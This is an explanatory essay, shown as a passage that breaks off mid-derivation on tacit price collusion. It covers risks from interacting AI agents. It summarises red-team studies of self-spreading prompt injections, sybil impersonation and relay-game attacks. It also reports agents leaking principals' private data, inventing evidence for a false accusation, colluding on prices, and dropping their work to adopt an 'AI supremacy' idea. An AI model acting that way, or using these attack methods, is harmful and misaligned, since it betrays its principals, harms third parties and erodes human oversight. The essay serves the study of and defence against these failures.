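# Risks from populations of interacting AI agents: their range, and how to decide which come first

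## What counts as a risk from a population of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans, acts through tools and adjusts to the results over many steps. Most agents today consist of a large language model plus software that lets the model search the web, send messages, run programs or spend money. For example, a system that finds an airline booking, files a complaint, reads the airline's reply and files again with the missing receipt is an agent, while a chatbot that only drafts the complaint is not. Acting through tools over many steps creates new ways to fail. According to *Agents of Chaos*, a paper on the safety of such systems, failures appear when a language model is combined with tools, memory and delegated authority, even when the model is strong at isolated tasks.

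That authority comes from the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Once many principals have agents, those agents come into contact and form an agent population, which is a group of agents that affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. Some of the contact is direct, through messages and offers. Much of it is indirect, through things the agents share, such as a market price, a server's capacity, or a web page that one agent writes and another reads.

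A population risk is a possible harm that arises from interaction between agents, or that interaction makes much worse. Tests of one agent at a time can miss it entirely. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) forecasts that millions of agents from different organisations will soon communicate, negotiate and transact with one another, and acknowledges that most safety evaluations still test models in isolation.

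### One team, or many principals

A hotel chain might run five agents, one each to forecast demand, set room rates, answer guests, order supplies and plan the cleaning. They are a team with a single principal, the chain, which can read every log, rewrite every instruction and switch all five off. If the agents get in one another's way, the chain suffers most of the harm.

Now suppose a traveller sends her own agent to book a room. It deals with the chain's rate-setting agent, a rival chain's agent, and a bank's agent that approves the payment. The setting is now multi-principal, meaning that the agents act for different principals, so no one party governs them all, and nobody holds all the logs. The agents' goals also legitimately differ, because the traveller wants a low price and the hotel wants a high one. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point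 out that better alignment (making each AI system pursue the goals its users or designers intend) does not remove this difficulty, because agents that serve their principals perfectly can still end up in conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

Teams can also produce population risks. Two robots in the same warehouse can block an aisle, each waiting for the other to move, even though each passed its own tests. Early in 2025, Hammond and colleagues described multi-agent systems of advanced AI as still rare, and those in use as often highly controlled, such as automated warehouses. The number of principals matters most when a problem has to be fixed, because a remedy is far easier to impose on agents that share a governing organisation, or at least an agreed set of rules.

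### A test for membership

Many of the harms that AI agents cause have little to do with other agents. One way to decide whether a harm counts as a population risk is to ask whether it would be just as large if each agent acted alone. If so, it is a single-agent problem that occurs many times, and the fix belongs in the individual agent.

"Alone" needs some care. Simply deleting the other agents gives odd answers, because a price-setting agent without any rivals is a monopolist. A better comparison keeps the rest of the world as it is and puts people or ordinary software in the other agents' places. Let *h*ᵢ be the harm that agent *i* does in that setting, and let *H* be the harm that all *n* agents do together. The part that belongs to the population is then

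*E* = *H* − (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ).

A harm with *E* = 0 stays off the list. If *E* is nearly as large as *H*, the whole harm goes on the list. If *E* falls between these extremes, only *E* counts. Three cases with invented figures show how this works.

The first example is a biased loan agent, which turns down one group of applicants more often than their finances warrant. Suppose 100 banks each run such an agent, and each agent wrongly refuses 50 people a year, for a total of 5,000. If human loan officers replaced the other 99 agents, the remaining one would still wrongly refuse 50 people a year, so *E* is zero and the harm fails the test, however unjust it is.

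The result depends on how one describes the harm. An applicant might try ten lenders, each of which wrongly refuses one in ten applicants like him. If the lenders err independently, the chance that all ten refuse him is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten run the same model on the same data, and so make the same mistakes, it is one in ten. The rate of wrong refusals per application is the same in both cases, but in the second many more people cannot borrow anywhere, and that harm passes the test. It is a correlated failure, in which many agents fail at the same time because they share a model, a data source or an environment.

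A scam that agents run against people is only partly a population risk, because an agent that writes to pensioners in the name of their bank does damage without any help. Suppose 1,000 such agents, working separately, would take $200 a day each, or $200,000 in all. If they share the messages that worked and the names of people who paid, and their daily takings rise to $500,000, the population risk is the additional $300,000. The first $200,000 is a matter for whoever tests and polices single agents.

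All of the harm from a price cartel between AI agents counts as a population risk. Suppose competition between petrol stations in a town would bring the price down to $1.55 a litre. If one agent raises its price to $1.80 while rivals who set their prices by hand don't follow, it loses customers and soon has to lower its price again. But two agents that have each learned that the other will follow can keep the price at $1.80. The 25-cent overcharge exists only because of how each agent responds to the other.

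Hammond and colleagues draw nearly the same boundary. They leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system, even the alignment problem, but add that this does not make the risk less important. They include risks that are much harder to deal with, or different in kind, once there are several agents. A test that compares only amounts of harm might miss such a risk. For example, a fraud of the same size may be far harder to trace when its steps are spread over twenty agents with twenty principals. It is sensible to include such cases and note that the difference lies in the remedy.

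*E* is harder to measure than to define, because someone has to observe the same agents both apart and together. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) cites experiments by Erisken and colleagues that compared groups of language models with the same models working singly. No linear combination of the individual results predicted how the group behaved. This is some evidence that testing each agent thoroughly and adding up the results would not be enough, although the experiments measured behaviour and not harm in the world.

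### From scams to economic collapse

The harms that pass this test, wholly or partly, range from familiar to catastrophic, and people in the field start from different points in that range. In *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact* (MIT Technology Review, 11 June 2026), the reporter Will Douglas Heaven discussed these harms with two people who decide which research gets funded. Rohin Shah directs research at Google DeepMind on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work). James Fox leads the Science of Trustworthy AI programme at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic foundation. Their organisations and several others had just announced a joint fund for research on how agents behave in large numbers.

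Shah and Fox both began with risks that were mostly stronger versions of what already happens on the internet: scams, other cyberattacks, and prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone places text where an agent will read it, and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. Shah described the method as looking at what humans do now and working out the agent version. Fox spoke of a digital commons that society depends on and that should not be allowed to fall into anarchy.

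Heaven then asked whether they were also considering worse cases, such as a general collapse of the economy. "Certainly not if we're talking by the end of the year," Shah said. When Heaven objected that this was only six months away, Shah laughed and revised his answer to "a while after that."

Shah gave a timescale but no probability, in an offhand reply to a journalist, so it would be easy to read too much into this exchange. He may have meant that collapse could become a serious worry some time after 2026, or only that he felt safe ruling it out for somewhat longer than six months. He did not say, on either reading, that it cannot happen. In June, he thought it would take a few more months for enough agents to be working throughout the economy to make the risks a real concern, and he hoped to have research under way before then.

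His method finds harms that have already occurred among humans, so researchers can count the victims and compare defences. But it misses harms that have no human precedent. Shah himself remarked that human institutions can do things that no individual can. If that holds for agents too, some harms may come from abilities that only the group has. Heaven mentions researchers, including a team at Google DeepMind, who have argued that artificial general intelligence might itself emerge from many agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model.

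In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) describe a new economic layer in which agents trade and coordinate at a scale and speed that people cannot directly oversee. They classify such economies by whether they arise spontaneously or by design, and by how separate they are from the human economy. They think the present course leads to a vast, unplanned agent economy whose effects pass readily into the human one. The dangers they name include worse inequality and systemic economic risk, which is the risk that a whole market, network or institution stops working rather than just one of its parts. Hammond and colleagues point to AI systems that already trade million-dollar assets or recommend actions to military commanders, and they expect agents to spread into energy, transport and other critical infrastructure.

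Refael Angel, a founder of the security company Akeyless, welcomed the new funding but warned in the same MIT Technology Review article that safety researchers can neglect boring problems that already exist in favor of exotic hypothetical ones. Fox observed that risks which were hypothetical a few years ago have since become real. The two remarks are compatible, because researchers can pay too little attention to present problems even if some hypothetical ones soon become real. Both are reasons for a list of risks to cover the whole range and to record whether each harm has happened yet.

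### Sorting by incentives

The broadest classification of multi-agent risks so far is in a report by Hammond and colleagues from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit that supports research on cooperation among AI systems. The report has 44 authors, but according to the report not all of them endorse every claim, so it reflects less of a consensus than that number suggests.

The classification begins with three failure modes, distinguished by whether we want the agents to cooperate and whether their goals agree. Miscoordination occurs when we want agents with the same goal to cooperate and they fail to, as when two of a firm's delivery robots meet in a corridor and keep moving to the same side. The term also covers agents of different principals whose goals are compatible, meaning that all of them could be met at once. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals harm one another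 or third parties although a better outcome was available. Fishing fleets whose agents each take a little more than the stock can bear, until no fish are left, would be in conflict even if no agent intended to harm the others. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in a way that breaks the rules or that designers or third parties have reason to oppose, as in the petrol station example.

Besides the failure modes, there are seven risk factors, conditions that can cause a failure largely regardless of the agents' incentives.

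- Information asymmetries exist where one agent knows what another does not, as when a seller's agent knows that a car has never been in an accident, the buyer's agent cannot check, and a sale that would have suited both falls through.
- Network effects are large changes in a group's behaviour that follow from small changes in its members or in the links between them; one agent's wrong figure, for instance, may enter a summary that hundreds of other agents copy.
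- Selection pressures arise from training and from users' choices, so that if customers keep whichever negotiating agent wins the most, agents that bully and bluff may become common without anyone having asked for them.
- Destabilising dynamics occur when agents adapt to one another and the adaptation feeds on itself, as with two sellers' agents that each set their price slightly above the other's and climb without limit.
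- Problems of commitment and trust prevent deals that both sides would welcome, for example when a buyer's agent will not pay first and a seller's agent will not ship first.
- Emergent agency means that a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has: one agent reads a company's staff list, another writes persuasive letters, a third sends mail, and only the three together can carry out a fraud.
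- Multi-agent security covers the new openings that attackers gain, such as a hidden instruction in one agent's mail that the agent forwards to all the agents it works with.

Hammond and colleagues classify each case by a failure mode and one or more factors. For example, information asymmetry can cause miscoordination between agents with the same goal and conflict between agents with different goals. They do not claim that the seven factors are exhaustive or mutually exclusive. They also note that some multi-agent risks come from incompetence or vulnerability, regardless of the agents' objectives. Those cases fit poorly in a scheme that first divides risks by incentives.

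### Sorting by feedback

Darius and colleagues at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin, published a different classification in December 2025. They call the Hammond report the closest work to their own, but they focus more narrowly on systemic risks that emerge from interaction. They define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that cannot be deduced from its components considered separately. Their definition of systemic risk covers breakdown, serious damage to social values, assets or goods, and slow erosion, such as political polarisation on social media.

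Incentives play little part in the scheme. Its first division follows the computer scientist Jochen Fromm, who in 2005 classified types of emergence by the feedback between the whole and its parts.

Type I has no feedback from the whole to the parts. A mechanical clock shows the time because its wheels turn, but the time shown doesn't affect the wheels. In Type II, the parts produce a pattern that then changes what the parts do. In Type IIa, some of this feedback amplifies and some dampens, so the system can settle down. In Type IIb, all of it pushes in one direction and the system is unstable; the standard example is a nuclear chain reaction. Type III has many such loops at once, as on a social media platform with its rival camps, ranking software and owner. Type IV is the appearance of entirely new kinds of system, such as life or culture. Darius and colleagues set it aside because they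 know of no example among artificial agents. They also set aside Type I, because it describes either fixed machinery or passive things like water molecules. They focus on risks of Types II and III, and single out IIb as the structure that usually leads to harm.

Their example of how little can separate IIa from IIb is the training of language models on web text. Models write some of that text, and some of what they write is false. Quality can hold as long as people correct the errors before the next round of training. If people don't, each generation of models learns the previous generation's errors and adds its own.

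The paper identifies 17 risks and groups them into seven categories. It draws them from such examples, a survey of earlier research, and two worked scenarios set in an electricity grid and a welfare system.

| Category | Risks in it |
|---|---|
| Communication | Too little communication for the task; overreaction to changes in what agents observe; communication that is beyond control |
| Start-up | Early and possibly wrong decisions that the system goes on repeating |
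| Limit (where the system ends up over time) | Falling quality as agents train on one another's output; errors that spread among closely coupled agents; herding; agents that adapt sensibly to a bad pattern and so strengthen it |
| Exit | Distrust that leads some agents to leave, and so weakens or destroys the system |
| Coalition-building | Echo chambers; control of many agents by a few; tacit collusion |
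| Resource management | Poor use of a shared resource; discriminatory allocation |
| Complexification | Unpredictable evolution; an unsafe whole made of safe parts; chaotic behaviour |

Support for the table's entries is uneven, even between two that it gives equal standing. The entry on poor use of shared resources rests on an experiment by Piatti and colleagues, who put 15 language models in charge of common resources in a simulation. Even the best model kept its resource going in fewer than 54% of cases. This is a direct measurement, but the models date from 2024 and newer ones have long since overtaken them. The risk that distrustful agents will leave comes from the welfare scenario, in which Darius and colleagues extrapolate from how citizens responded when governments used flawed automated systems on them. Nobody has yet observed agents doing the same on behalf of their principals.

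### One retailer, sorted twice

The following hypothetical case falls under both schemes. A retailer cuts the price of a games console at noon. Twenty thousand households have shopping agents, most of which run on the same few models and read the same price-comparison feed. All of the agents reach the retailer's site within two seconds, and the site goes down.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20,000 agents each visit a site to make one purchase, that the server can complete 2,000 purchases per second, and that every agent that fails tries again each second until it gets through. Spread over an hour, the visits come to fewer than six per second, but if they all arrive within two seconds, they come to 10,000 per second. If turning an agent away takes the server no work, the load peaks at 18,000 requests in second two and every agent has been served after ten seconds, although the 20,000 purchases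 have taken 100,000 requests. If turning an agent away takes a fifth of the work of a sale, refusing the first 10,000 requests uses the server's entire capacity. No one buys anything, the next second brings 20,000 requests, and the site stays down until the agents stop trying.

The case easily passes the membership test, because one shopping agent does no harm among 19,999 human shoppers who arrive at different times over the afternoon.

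In the scheme of Hammond and colleagues, the type of failure depends on how many consoles there are. If there are enough for everybody, the agents' goals are compatible, all the households could have been served within the hour, and the failure is miscoordination. If there are only 500, then 19,500 households must go without, each agent gains by being first, and the rush is a conflict, which economists would call a social dilemma because what benefits each agent makes things worse for all. It would become collusion if, for instance, resellers' agents had agreed to buy up the stock together. Among the scheme's factors, the common models and the common feed fall under network effects, where Hammond and colleagues place correlated failures. The retries are destabilising dynamics. No agent knows how many others are on their way, which is an information asymmetry or close to one.

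The remedy depends on how many consoles are in stock. If the problem is miscoordination, the agents only need a signal, such as a time slot for each, because every agent does well by following it. With 500 consoles, an agent that ignores its slot and comes early gets a console, so the retailer needs a rule that removes the advantage of speed, such as a lottery among everyone who applies before the evening.

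Darius and colleagues would not need to know the stock. In their terms, the server's capacity is a shared resource that the agents use badly, and the type of emergence depends on what happens after the first failure. The agents together slow the site, and the slow site causes each of them to try again. If that is the only feedback, the case is Type IIb. If the agents are programmed to double their waiting time after each failure, the longer waits add a dampening influence, which moves the case towards the stable Type IIa. The feedback analysis therefore leads to a repair that an analysis of incentives could easily miss, and that the makers of a few widely used agents could carry out without the retailer.

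Two of their other labels, herding and strong coupling, need caution here. In herding as they describe it, agents react to what other agents do, for example by buying because a price is already rising. Agents that all read one feed at noon are not yet reacting to one another, though they would be if the site showed a "trending" badge and the agents gave it weight. Strong coupling needs the same caution because Darius and colleagues say explicitly that its main cause is agents' reliance on one another, as opposed to agents reaching the same decision independently. Their subject is also systemic risk, and one shop that is shut for an hour hardly qualifies. The rush might qualify if it brought down a payment service that hundreds of shops relied on.

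An analyst would check incentives under one scheme and feedback under the other, and using both helps her understand a case. But neither scheme is enough to decide whether the retailer's bad hour deserves attention before the petrol cartel. For that, she would need at least an estimate of how likely each harm is and how severe it would be, including its extent and how far it can be undone. Darius and colleagues define risk, in its technical sense, as an assessment based on the probability of an event and the extent of its impact, but they give neither for any of their 17 entries, and they leave prevention to later work. Hammond and colleagues write that new evaluation methods are needed before anyone can know how likely and how severe multi-agent risks are.

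The labels also don't indicate, even indirectly, how large a harm is. Type IIb covers both the retailer's jammed website and a crash on a national exchange. Miscoordination covers both two robots in a corridor and two air-defence systems that each leave an incoming missile to the other. Counting labels doesn't help either, because the factors overlap. The retailer's lost hour involves three of the seven factors, while a cartel that overcharges a whole city for years may involve only one.

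## Everyday internet harms: fraud, spam and instructions that spread between agents

Online fraud depends on volume. Nearly all strangers ignore a scammer's messages, so he makes money only if the few who pay bring in more than all the attempts cost. Suppose one target in 10,000 pays, and pays $500. Each attempt then brings in five cents on average. Writing every message by hand costs more than that, so scammers send everyone the same crude text or pursue only the most promising targets. If an agent can research a target, write to her and answer her questions for one cent, the same scheme earns an average of four cents per attempt, and the scammer profits by trying everyone he can reach.

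These figures are invented, and the real cost of running agents may still protect many people. In February 2026, Axios' *The bot population bomb* predicted that social platforms, review sites and marketplaces would fill with bot impostors and spam, but described swarms of agents as expensive to run. Attackers can sometimes pass that cost on to their victims, as one of the experiments below shows.

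Agents can also work at all hours. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running personal agents, a timer wakes the agent every half hour by default to deal with whatever needs attention. A scam that reaches the agent at three in the morning may be over before its principal gets up. In practice, agents have worked less independently. *Agents of Chaos*, which followed six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in early 2026, reports that scheduled tasks often failed to run and that people triggered most of the agents' actions.

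Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum that only AI agents may join, gave the public an early look at agents in large numbers. *Agents of Chaos* reports 2.6 million registrations within a few weeks. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports tens of thousands of agents interacting there at its peak, which is probably a better measure of activity because one person can register many agents. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an early agents-only social network that drew tens of thousands of agents within days and then quickly filled with spam and scams. The article does not name the network, though the description fits Moltbook. It also does not count the scams or the agents that fell for them.

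### Agents as victims

A person who falls for a scam usually still has to take a step such as logging in to her bank, and may reconsider before she does. An agent may already have the login. It may also share its weaknesses with thousands of other agents that run on the same model, so an attacker can practise on his own copy until he finds an attack that works.

*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, defines a trap as content in a web page or other digital resource built to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent. It sorts traps by what they attack, which may be the agent's perception, reasoning, memory, actions or dealings with other agents, or its human overseer's ability to check it. A page may contain text that agents read but people cannot see. A false entry in a document collection may sit for months until an agent looks up the subject and takes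 the entry for fact. A trap for the overseer works through the agent's reports, which may be so long and technical that the overseer ends up approving whatever they recommend.

The attack success rates that Franklin and colleagues collect vary widely, partly because the tests have different definitions of success. Hidden instructions in 280 web pages changed between 15% and 29% of the summaries that models wrote, depending on the model. In the WASP benchmark, simple injections got agents to take at least some steps for the attacker in up to 86% of scenarios, but the agents completed the attacker's whole plan much less often. In simulated banking tasks, agents emailed personal details to an attacker about 20% of the time. An estimate of losses should use the rate of completed attacks rather than the 86%.

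*Agents of Chaos* reports that AI agents refused requests that sounded harmful but mostly complied with harmful requests that sounded harmless. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents, which had email accounts, persistent memory and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. One researcher, who had no authority over an agent called Ash, told it that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subjects and then, on request, the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to give out a social security number from its principal's mail, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent sent it with the number, a bank account and medical details included.

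The paper also reports cases where the agents did not fail, including an unsuccessful attempt to get one to help forge email. Its stated aim was to establish that serious vulnerabilities exist, for which one example is enough, and it does not estimate how often agents fail.

Most of this is not a population risk by the test in the previous section. Ash would have leaked the same 124 records if every other agent had been a person. Such a weakness becomes a population risk when one agent's mistake causes the next agent to make one.

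### How an instruction passes from agent to agent

An ordinary prompt injection affects the agent that reads it. In a company with many agents, this may limit what an attacker can do, because the agents that read outside mail and web pages often have few permissions, while the agents that can query the customer database or make payments may never read anything from outside.

An instruction that also tells its reader to pass it on can spread from one agent to another. For example, one agent reads a document containing the instruction and copies it into a report. A second agent treats the report as a colleague's work and copies the instruction into its own. When the instruction reaches an agent with access to customer records, that agent adds the records to its message, and a later agent sends them outside the company. The attacker needs to reach only the first agent.

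Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, built such chains from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent saw only part of the conversation, instructions that did not copy themselves struggled to get past the second agent. Self-copying instructions did get past it, but they succeeded about 20% less often than when every agent saw all the messages, because a single agent that failed to pass the text on could break the chain. GPT-4o recognised and ignored the attack more often than GPT-3.5 did. But it was more dangerous once compromised, because it copied the text accurately and carried out the instructions properly, while GPT-3.5 often got them wrong.

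Both models are long out of date, so the success rates are weak evidence about present systems. Lee and Tiwari's second experiment is more useful now because it shows which conditions the spread depends on. They simulated small towns in which 10 to 50 agents met in random pairs and talked. One agent started with a self-copying instruction. In a town of 10, every agent had it after 4.7 turns on average, and in a town of 50 after about 11, so five times the population took little more than twice as long. The spread was nearly exponential at first and slowed as fewer agents were left without the instruction.

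That happened only when the instruction also manipulated the agents' memory. Each agent recalled just three memories at a time, which the software chose by relevance, recency and an importance score that the language model assigned. If the instruction led the model to give it a high score, the agent kept recalling it. Without that manipulation, the agents stopped recalling it, and the number of carriers fell to zero within a few turns.

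### When spread takes off

Epidemiologists describe the same pattern in diseases with a single number, *R*, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For an instruction that spreads between agents,

*R* = contacts per day × chance that a contact takes hold × days active.

A contact takes hold if the second agent adopts the instruction and will pass it on. An agent is active for as long as it keeps passing the instruction on. This can end when someone cleans the agent's memory, for example, or when the text drops out of it. If *R* is above 1, each generation of carriers is larger than the one before, and if it is below 1, the spread dies out.

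If each agent deals with 20 others a day, each contact has a 2% chance of passing on the instruction, and someone cleans each carrier after three days, then a carrier passes the instruction to an average of *R* = 20 × 0.02 × 3 = 1.2 others. If 100 agents carry it at the start, the tenth generation has 100 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 620, new carriers, and about 3,200 agents have carried it in all. A generation lasts at most three days, so this takes no more than a month.

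Now suppose that a better model or a warning halves the chance to 1%. *R* falls to 0.6, and the tenth generation has less than one new carrier. In total, about 250 agents ever carry the instruction, including the original 100. Halving the chance prevents more than nine-tenths of the cases through the tenth generation, and most of the cases that would have followed.

Papadopoulos and colleagues give a version of the same rule, in which an instruction tends to spread exponentially once agents meet more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the probability that each contact passes it on. The agents in the example meet 60 others in their three days, which is above the threshold of 50 for a 2% probability but below the threshold of 100 for 1%.

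The formula gives averages, so it doesn't account for chance. With *R* at 1.2, an outbreak that starts from a single carrier still has about a 30% chance of ending there, with the instruction passed to nobody, and about a two in three chance of dying out eventually. An attacker can make this unlikely by starting the outbreak in many places at once.

It also treats every contact as a meeting with a new agent. An agent that deals with the same five colleagues all day can't infect 60 others, however many messages it sends. As an instruction spreads through a closed group, a growing share of contacts are with agents that already carry it, which is why growth levelled off in Lee and Tiwari's towns.

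Uneven contact rates, by contrast, raise *R*. Suppose that nine agents in ten have 10 contacts a day and the tenth has 110, as a booking service's agent might. The average is still 20, but more than half of all contacts involve the busy agents. An instruction therefore usually reaches one of them early, and the average carrier then has 65 contacts a day, not 20. *R* becomes 65 × 0.02 × 3 = 3.9. Halving the chance that a contact takes hold lowers *R* only to about 2, so the instruction keeps spreading.

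Finally, *R* measures how far an instruction spreads but not how much damage it does. An instruction that makes agents end every message with a joke may have a higher *R* than one that empties its first victim's bank account but never reaches a second agent.

### Attacks on a live network

Microsoft Research tested attacks of this kind on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a human principal and ran on one of several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class variants. A timer activated the agents every few minutes. They posted in a forum, sent direct messages, held meetings, paid one another and traded goods. By the time of the tests, they had been interacting for weeks. As protections, the platform made agents wait 30 minutes between posts, limited how often they could use tools, and removed their access to some tools if others voted their reputation down.

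In the first test, the attacker sent one agent a single message, framed as a relay game. It asked the agent to send back private data about its principal's wallet and forward the instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached the limits on what they could do. By then it had used over 100 language model calls, which the victims' principals paid for.

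Each agent forwarded the message to one other, and the forwarding always worked, so *R* was 1 and the message moved through the group without multiplying. No agent refused. A simple cap on activity ended the attack, and it would have stopped a harmless loop just as well.

A second attack spread a false claim. The attacker got one agent, called Bob by Microsoft Research, to post in the forum that another agent was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few more to support the post. It drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Bob wrote 108 of them, and other agents made up evidence, such as a claim that the accused had been probing for access permissions. An agent that objected got more downvotes than upvotes. Bob's principal had neither written nor approved the accusation, and nothing in the forum led back to the attacker.

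Checking a request did not always protect the agents. In a third test, the attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each wrote to the victim about the same invented audit and said the other two could confirm it. Many victims checked, found that everyone agreed, and handed over details of their private conversations. One added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Others refused, and one pointed out that agreement among the senders did not prove their authority.

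Franklin and colleagues include this method, in which one party poses as several, among their traps for groups of agents. They describe traps for groups and for human overseers as more theoretical than the rest, and expect them to emerge as agent economies grow. But The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes Franklin as writing on social media that none of the attacks is theoretical and that every type has a documented proof of concept. A proof of concept shows that an attack can work in conditions a researcher chose, but not how well it works elsewhere. The Microsoft tests go further for this one method, because the victims were agents with jobs and acquaintances on a working platform.

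The fourth attack went through a go-between. The attacker told one agent that its job was to help another settle in and report back on how things were set up. The go-between wrote its own friendly questionnaire, and within five messages it had learned and passed on the disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact of the other agent's principal. The victim never heard from the attacker, so anyone trying to find the attacker would have needed a record of who had told what to whom across the whole platform.

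These are case studies, without success rates, by people who knew the platform well. Some of the models were already old, and the attackers could choose when and whom to attack, as real attackers can. The tests do show that agents with different principals passed on instructions, accusations and private data in ways that testing each agent alone would have missed. Microsoft Research had seen a milder form of this in its earlier Magentic Marketplace experiments, where failures spread through a simulated market as fast as useful information did.

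Some of the agents also began to defend themselves. One started posting warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions only told it in general terms to protect its principal's data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the top posts on the same forum that had carried the false accusation. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

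Microsoft Research proposes remedies that correspond to the three terms of the formula. Limiting how often agents may send messages reduces contacts. Training models to treat other agents' messages as untrusted reduces the chance that a contact takes hold. Quarantining agents that behave like carriers reduces the days active. Because the terms multiply, halving each divides *R* by eight, so three mediocre defences may reduce *R* more than one good one.

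### Evidence that spread is easy to stop

The best reason not to rank this risk too high comes from a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the Swiss university EPFL. They studied ideas and goals that spread because agents that adopt them persuade others. Some were benign, such as a love of whales, and some were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over humans. For the tests, a language model rewrote the starting messages over many rounds and kept those that spread best.

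In one setting, six agents worked together on a programming project, and one of them carried such a message from the start. An agent counted as converted only if it wrote clear support for the idea into its own memory file. The message about AI supremacy took hold in agents that ran on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, some of which dropped their work to serve the cause. It did not take hold in any agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones, and newer and stronger models tended to resist better, with exceptions. Actions that might have been dangerous outside the experiment were rare, but in one of 20 trials an agent sent commands to the system that hosted it.

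Much of the spread also came directly from the first carrier, which could write to every other agent. When it could reach only one agent, which then had to persuade the rest, few adopted the idea. This matters for *R* because a message that depends on one carrier to keep sending it will not grow from generation to generation.

The second setting tested that directly. Agents met in pairs, exchanged a few messages and then lost all memory of the meeting except what they had saved in files. Some messages survived ten such meetings in a row, but many changed on the way. One that began as praise of American dominance ended as a note on how much agents depend on the Linux operating system. It spread just as well after losing its original meaning. Messages that kept their meaning mostly did so because they included an instruction to copy them exactly, which a filter could look for.

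The most useful result for a defender is that a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune. If immunity were complete, the spread would die out at an *R* of 1.2 once slightly more than a sixth of the agents had the warning. In the uneven network, where *R* was 3.9, about three-quarters of the agents would need it if they were chosen at random. Warning only the busiest tenth would work better, because those agents carry most of the traffic, and *R* among the rest would fall to about 0.3.

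Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the danger is real but currently limited. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, accepts that they found the danger easy to mitigate, but suggests that this may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread among real agents. A message that researchers evolve in a laboratory may be stranger, and so easier to spot, than a bad habit that agents pick up from one another at work. He points to the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, in which some of OpenAI's agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were already doing it. He also cites work by Weckbecker and colleagues on influence that passes between models through subtle associations in text. A filter would have trouble catching this influence, since the text contains nothing that looks like an instruction.

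These findings are in some tension with Microsoft's, where one message passed through six agents without resistance. The models differed, and so did what the messages asked for. Microsoft's message was a friendly request to play a relay game, which does not look like an ideology, and forwarding a message is a smaller step than adopting a cause. A warning about ideas that spread might not have prepared the agents for a game. I expect the immunity to hold best against the kind of message the warning describes.

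### Frequency and losses in real use

All of these numbers come from tests. None of the studies above measured how often agents defraud people or one another in ordinary use, or how much money their victims lose. The flood of spam on an agents-only network was observed outside the laboratory, but without figures. Franklin and colleagues cite a case in which a single crafted email caused Microsoft's M365 Copilot, a commercial office assistant, to send confidential material to an outsider. The case shows that a product on the market was vulnerable, but it does not document any losses.

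Reliable figures may take a long time to appear, even if such fraud becomes common. In several of the Microsoft tests, the principals did not know that their agents had given anything away. A bank that sees a payment from an agent with a valid login may have no reason to record it as fraud, and a victim who reports it may not know whether a person, an agent or a chain of agents deceived their agent. For now, anyone ranking these harms should treat the frequency of such fraud as unknown rather than low.

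There are still good reasons to think these harms are likely. People already commit these frauds. Agents already hold passwords and read messages from strangers, and simple attacks have repeatedly worked against them in tests.

Most of the damage can also be undone. Banks can refund payments and replace account numbers, principals can change passwords and restore files, and operators can wipe an agent's memory and restart it. When Ash disabled its own email to protect a stranger's secret, its principal reinstalled the mail software by hand. Repair is harder when an instruction has spread among agents with many principals, because each principal has to clean their own agent, and a single overlooked one can start the spread again. Some losses are permanent, because an attacker who has learned private information, such as someone's medical schedule, will still know it after the systems are repaired.

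## Overpricing, congestion and bad bargains in agent markets

Agents can also do harm in a market when nobody has attacked them and each one does what its principal wants. Sellers' agents may together keep prices high. A weak buying agent may overpay a stronger selling agent, and many agents may make the same choice and all queue for the same service.

### How prices stay high without an agreement

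Suppose two shops sell the same phone charger online, and each charger costs them $10. Every day, 100 customers buy from whichever shop is cheaper, if the price is $20 or less. If both shops charge $20, they split the customers and earn $500 a day each. A shop that cuts its price to $19.99 gets all 100 customers and earns $999 that day. But if the other shop responds by selling at cost from the next day on, the first shop gains $499 once and loses $500 every day after that.

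The shops can keep prices high without communicating, as long as each expects the other to respond to a price cut with one of its own. Economists call this tacit collusion to distinguish it from a cartel's explicit agreement.

Whether a price cut pays depends on how much the seller values later profits. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar of profit one period from now, where a period is the time rivals take to respond. If δ is 0.9, a dollar in the next period is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar in the period after that is worth 81 cents. A profit of one dollar in every period, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

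Now take *n* equal sellers who together earn a profit of π per period at the high price. Each earns π/*n* per period as long as all of them hold the price. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent earns almost π once and nothing afterwards. Holding the price is at least as good as cutting it if

(π/*n*) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

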